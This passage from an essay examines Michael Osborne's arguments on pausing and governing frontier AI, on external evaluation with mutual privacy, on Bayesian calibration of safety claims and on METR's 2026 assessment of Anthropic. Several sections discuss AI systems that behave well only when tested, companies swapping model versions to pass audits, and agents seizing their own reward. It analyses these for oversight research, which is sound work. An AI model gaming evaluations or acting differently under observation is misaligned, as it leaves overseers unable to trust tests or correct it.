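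Osborne had made much the same complaint about unreliable chatbots, so she and Narayanan were closer on present harms than the argument over the letter suggests. They differed on whether to contain the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the nuclear comparison misleading because the knowledge of how to build language models is already widespread, and they are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons. A compressed model with abilities in the same class as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to regulate AI applications through product safety and consumer protection.

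This is a good argument against trying to contain models already released. It is weaker against the letter, which concerned only the next generation of systems, and very few companies could build those. But if the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling, a pause can only delay its spread. Osborne had asked for time, so this limits what her remedy can achieve more than it refutes it.

The letter also annoyed some of the researchers it cited. Its first reference is "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In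 their reply, which the Distributed AI Research Institute published as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”*, they blame present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and ask regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The accusation of hype now looks mistaken about capabilities, because frontier AI soon went far beyond GPT-4. The point about responsibility has held up better, and Osborne would probably accept most of it, since she often blames the companies herself.

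No pause followed. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the laboratories carried on and no government imposed a moratorium.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and strong public support for it. It is unclear whether Osborne signed the statement, and her support for a six-month pause does not commit her to an open-ended ban.

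### The argument that restraint helps rivals

Opponents of a pause can accept that racing is dangerous and still think stopping would make things worse. If careful companies stop, less careful ones catch up and may set the standards for everyone. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, complained that the 2023 letter was aimed mainly at OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was then the most powerful model, and would give other companies time to improve their own models. Many of those companies employed signatories of the letter.

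The list of signatories gives him some support. It includes the chief executive of Stability AI and several researchers at DeepMind, while Cherwell found nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic a week after publication. That doesn't make the signatories insincere, but pausing at the level of GPT-4 would have had a practical problem. More companies would have reached that level during the pause, and they might then all have started their next training runs together, so the race could have resumed with more competitors.

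The same argument applies to China, and Osborne's own evidence strengthens it. If the first country to master AI may gain an enormous military advantage, an American government that stopped alone would take a very large risk. Hogarth liked the idea of AI as a public good, but thought it naive to expect a great leap towards it when states and companies had such conflicting interests and international institutions were so weak.

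All this is a strong case against stopping alone, but it applies less to the verifiable pause among all key actors that Osborne signed up to, or to the international regime she suggested to MPs. Neither exists, and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Stopping alone or together

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such commitments are a form of if-then commitment, in which a company promises to take a stated safety measure if its AI reaches a stated capability. If a company that set out to build safer AI will not promise to stop alone, its competitors are unlikely to. This is what one would expect from Osborne's account of competitive pressure, but her opponents would have expected it too.

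An agreement among companies would be closer to her remedy, and OpenAI had raised the idea before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The letter quotes OpenAI as saying that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models, and says that this point had come. Under such an agreement, a company could slow down without losing its position to the others that signed.

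The companies would still have to agree on what to measure. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but developers can also make models more capable with better training methods, so a limit on computing power alone might slow the race without stopping it. A limit on capability would address the concern more directly but be harder to check. Osborne thinks an if-then commitment can be no better than the monitoring that shows whether a company has reached the stated capability. The same would be true of a shared limit.

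An agreement among companies would not end the race between countries. That would take an international agreement that included both the United States and China, and its effect would depend heavily on its terms.

A country could sign an agreement that only required it to keep humans in control and disclose accidents, and still go on racing. The kind of regime Osborne has in mind would also need independent checks, because otherwise neither the US nor China could tell whether the other had slowed down.

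## What Osborne wants governments to regulate

Osborne wanted governments to judge AI application by application, under a few general principles that countries would ideally share, because she did not expect anyone to arrive at a single definition of AI. AI includes many kinds of algorithm, and nobody understands intelligence well. When Greg Clark asked her to define AI at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2023, she said the government's description seemed about right. It relied on two features, adaptiveness and autonomy, meaning that AI learns and can act on people's behalf.

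She also warned that if a law covers only the decisions a machine makes alone, a company can escape it by paying someone to approve whatever the machine recommends, which she called "rubber-stamping". When the MP Graham Stringer asked whether AI might help decide which prisoners get early parole, she thought it could play some role. But a person would have to supervise the decisions and check the algorithm for illegal bias, and the system would need some way of explaining its output. It is hard to write a law that separates careful supervision from rubber-stamping, because both can leave the same record of a person's approval.

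Later in the session she divided AI governance into normative questions about which uses a society should forbid and technical questions about how a permitted system must perform. The technical questions include whether a system has to explain its decisions, withstand attacks or come with guarantees.

Manish Patel, who runs the healthcare AI firm Jiva.ai, gave the committee an example of why both matter. An algorithm seemed extremely good at finding breast cancer in scans, until an analysis showed that it was looking at one corner of the image, where someone had printed the result. Nobody would want to ban the search for cancer, so only a technical standard could have caught the fault.

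Osborne gave facial recognition by the police as her example of a use to forbid, saying it "should just be outlawed". When Stringer and Clark asked why, she said that perhaps she had gone too far, but that governments should at least consider a ban because bias is very hard to remove from AI. This reason is technical, so it would no longer apply if someone built an unbiased system. People who object to the police identifying everyone in a crowd would still want the ban, and might worry more as the technology improved. Osborne had listed privacy among the harms of AI earlier in the session, but she did not mention it here.

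### Banning uses and banning designs

Cohen, by contrast, told the committee that "AI" was the wrong concept to regulate, because the danger he feared came only from agents that plan far ahead using a learned model of the world. He wanted to prohibit that class of algorithm and leave the rest alone. Inspectors would examine the design of the program that produced a system, since he doubted that they could interpret the finished system's reasoning. He also doubted that extensive testing would reveal whether a system would do something catastrophic.

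Osborne endorsed all of this and then introduced her own distinction. Neither approach needs a definition of AI, and a country could adopt both. But a regulator who judges applications cannot act until there is an application. An agent that might seize control of its own reward is dangerous whether its owner bought it to trade shares or to schedule trains, and perhaps before anyone has bought it. Judging AI case by case therefore does not cover the outcome Osborne fears most, so she also needs something like Cohen's ban. She did not tell MPs how the two would work together.

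Cohen's distinction between imitators and planners has also become harder to apply, because developers now commonly add reinforcement learning to language models that first learned to imitate people. A regulator would have to decide how much reinforcement learning turns an imitator into a planner, and would need to know exactly how the company had trained its model.

### Taking power from the technology companies

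Companies rarely volunteer such information, and in 2023 Osborne thought they had too much power to be left to decide whether to share it. She told Computer Weekly that technology firms had recruited university researchers "wholesale" over the previous ten years. Research had come to depend on huge datasets, computing power and skilled engineers that few others could afford. She also thought that being large helped companies grow larger, because a company with information from around the world can tailor its products to a particular place better than a small local competitor.

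She wanted governments to give public institutions better access to computing power and to restrict what companies can patent. She suggested data trusts, in which trustees manage information on behalf of the people it describes. She also called for technical standards on transparency and reliability, and for bans on the most harmful practices, like the bans in the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal.

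The patent proposal looks the weakest. A patent grants a monopoly but requires the inventor to publish the method, and AI companies also protect themselves by keeping their methods secret. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe that companies often leave a new model's architecture (its internal structure) out of their technical reports for competitive reasons. Tighter limits on patents would not change this and might make secrecy more attractive.

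Public computing power would probably do more, but it conflicts with some of Osborne's other concerns. In her University of Oxford profile she worries about rogue states, and about criminals who could copy someone's voice from social media and phone that person's parents to ask for money. She told Computer Weekly that laboratories already make viruses more dangerous to study them, and that a capable AI might persuade a worker to release one. Every additional institution with a powerful model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it, and may also be another competitor in the race she wants to stop.

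The seriousness of this conflict depends on what governments share. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Giving universities computing time to test existing models creates much less risk, and it gives the public a source of knowledge that the companies do not control. Osborne did not make this distinction in the interview, but her research has since concentrated on testing.

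She has a commercial interest in the subject. Mind Foundry, which she co-founded, sells what Computer Weekly calls "responsible AI" and employs 76 people, according to her Oxford profile. Rules requiring transparency and reliability would probably help it against less careful competitors. At the hearing, she described its work for the Scottish police as the right way to use AI in policing. That work included processing case reports and picking out relevant text to unify databases. Clark had introduced her as the company's co-founder, so the committee knew of the connection. Her commercial interest is no reason to reject her argument about monopolies, but it does make a second opinion on which kinds of police AI are harmless worth having.

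She called more explicitly for democratic control that October, in response to a speech by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), she said that only "a small number of opaque tech firms" really governed the technology at the time.

### Letting outsiders test private models

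Democracies can hardly govern a product that only its maker understands. In external evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI system test it. In a 2025 position paper, Osborne, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager argue that this works only if both the company and the evaluators can keep some information private, and that existing arrangements do too little to protect the evaluators' privacy.

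Companies have obvious reasons to keep their models' weights and training data secret. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and the training data may contain personal information or expose the company to copyright claims. But evaluators need some of this information. They may need it, for instance, to tell whether a model has worked something out or remembered it. GPT-4 impressed researchers by writing code that drew a unicorn, which is less remarkable if many such drawings were in its training data. Evaluators also need a version without safeguards to find the most dangerous things a model can do, and the company has good reason to keep that version private.

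Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and the next score will partly measure memory. Questions about cyberattacks could be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues also want to protect testing methods, and cite the Volkswagen case. The cars' software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, which all closely matched the official procedure. An AI company could cheat more easily by substituting a different version of its system, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

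The paper defines the problem with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other, with *C* for the company and *E* for the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem when

*P*_C ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_C ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The company wants assurance that the evaluators are keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch them work. The company then sees the test questions, even though it may not need them.

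Evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the company's computers and have to trust that nobody is recording the questions. They have little bargaining power, because the tests are voluntary and the company can withdraw. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) still uses voluntary agreements as its benchmark for the access leading evaluators routinely get.

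Bucknall and colleagues consider several remedies, including a trusted intermediary that could see everything and tell each side only what it is entitled to know. This needs no new technology, but the company would have to give up some control. Another option is zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. These can protect a company's model during an audit, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would guarantee evaluators that the company was not logging their questions.

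The third possibility is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip that can run a test while hiding data from the people involved. A 2024 trial used one to protect both sides, but it could run only standard benchmark tests and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. Until such methods mature, companies could at least give every version of a model its own identifier, so evaluators can check that the public is getting the version they tested.

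One reasonable objection to keeping audit methods secret from companies is that it limits how much they can help auditors. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback, but reply that deeper access to the model would bring many of the same benefits and that independence may be worth some wasted effort.

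But keeping the test private only prevents the company from preparing for it. It doesn't help if the model can detect the test.

### Safety claims with an expiry date

Osborne's Bayesian Governance Lab studies the limits of testing as one of its main subjects. On her Future of Life Institute page, she says that a useful safety claim is calibrated, open to audit, and explicit about its assumptions and when it expires. Claims are calibrated if, for example, those made with 90% confidence turn out to be true about 90% of the time.

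A simple example, which is an illustration and not Osborne's own, shows what this adds to an ordinary score. Suppose that a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Let θ be its true failure rate, and suppose that beforehand the evaluators considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ | no failures) = 1001 × (1 − θ)^1000

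The mean of this distribution is 1/1002, or about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound, *u*, solves (1 − *u*)^1001 = 0.05, which gives about 0.3%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a system with a perfect test score would still fail about a thousand times a day if people used it a million times daily. Evaluators would need roughly three million tests without a failure to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

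Both figures depend on the assumptions. If the 1,000 tests are rewordings of the same ten questions, they are much weaker evidence. If developers update the system, the figures apply only to the old version. And if the system behaves differently when tested, the figures apply only to its behaviour in tests.

If there is just a 10% chance of this, and the failure rate in real use could then equally well be anything from 0 to 100%, the mean rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and the upper bound from 0.3% to 50%. More tests of the same kind would not help, since a system that behaves well only under observation would pass them too. The result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, and the tests provide no evidence about it.

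Osborne treats it as an open question whether test data can, even in principle, reveal how a system will behave in use. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* is more definite, arguing that checking the most consequential claims requires inspecting a model's internal workings, although methods for doing so are not yet sufficient.

The lab also aims to make limited testing more informative. Nobody can try every possible input, so Osborne wants evaluators to choose each new test based on what they already believe and what the test would cost. She is interested, too, in changepoint detection, which uses statistics to detect when a process starts to behave differently. This matters for an if-then commitment, because a company that notices too late that its AI has reached the stated capability will break its promise without realising it.

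Some delay is probably unavoidable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested a detection method on simulated scores in which the pace of AI progress suddenly changed. The method recognised a doubling of the pace about three months after it happened, by which time AI had made about six months of progress at the old rate. Raising the noise in the data from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The method raised false alarms fairly often.

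### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR faced this problem in practice in November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which is what Osborne means by recursive self-improvement.

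METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, so it was much better placed than someone working from public test scores. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The public and most governments therefore have to take METR's word for it. Someone who fears the AI race cannot easily dismiss Anthropic's reason. Osborne wants claims that others can audit and also wants the race to stop, but publishing this evidence so that others can audit it might speed up the race.

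Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR said in a separate review that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

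Letting a company's expectations trigger a threshold is a sensible precaution if measurements arrive late, but it also makes the timing of the company's promise depend on its own forecast. By Osborne's standard, such a forecast should include a confidence level and a date after which nobody should rely on it. METR's estimate needs similar care, because it covers well-specified tasks and much of AI research isn't well specified.

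### British and American policy in late 2026

Britain has an official evaluator but has not made evaluation compulsory. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the institute is more transparent than any voluntary scheme because it publishes reports and shares its testing software. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluation mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. By December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

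The government has gone further in managing the risks of its own use of AI. In September 2026 it published a risk management toolkit for the public sector and a roadmap for making outside AI assurance a profession. This is close to the technical half of what Osborne asked for. However, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the toolkit calls for testers who are independent of the project team but doesn't address whether they use the same family of AI models as the system they are testing. If they do, they may share its blind spots, and their tests are less independent than they look. Trager, in *All articles by Professor Robert Trager*, welcomes the government's plan for AI assurance but wants it to be bolder.

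Britain also has limited leverage. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Agentic inequality* page, Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the world's most advanced AI. A British law could do little about a model that its American developer chose not to offer in Britain.

The United States has intervened more forcefully but less openly. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November,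 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Osborne wanted states to restrain the technology companies, and the US government has shown that it can. But she also wanted democratic control and claims that outsiders can check. If officials decide in private which models the public may use, control has moved from the companies to the government but is still opaque.

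### The case for waiting

In his 2023 speech, Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for a technology they do not yet understand. Osborne's own description of the evidence helps Sunak's case. If capable observers disagree about what today's models can do, Parliament has little basis for choosing a threshold.

Early rules could also strengthen the companies she wants to weaken, since a large firm can afford a compliance department more easily than a start-up or a university. Bucknall and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed duty to allow evaluation could seriously compromise model security. Matthias Holweg objected in the University of Oxford comments that companies would follow a single global standard, probably the EU's, and that British rules were largely irrelevant to them.

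Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Sunak was exaggerating how little people know. He pointed out that the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and laws against discrimination had set out what society expected long before modern AI existed. His argument is good on normative questions, because a parliament does not need a benchmark to decide whether the police may scan faces in a crowd. It is less convincing on technical questions, such as how much acceleration in AI research is too much.

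Waiting may not produce the missing evidence, because the companies hold much of it. Osborne and Barez argue that existing instruments cannot show whether humans are losing control of AI, but that better ones offer a realistic way to control both AI and the companies that own it. A law requiring companies to identify their model versions and give evaluators secure access would be easier to defend against Sunak's objection than a limit on a capability that nobody can yet measure.
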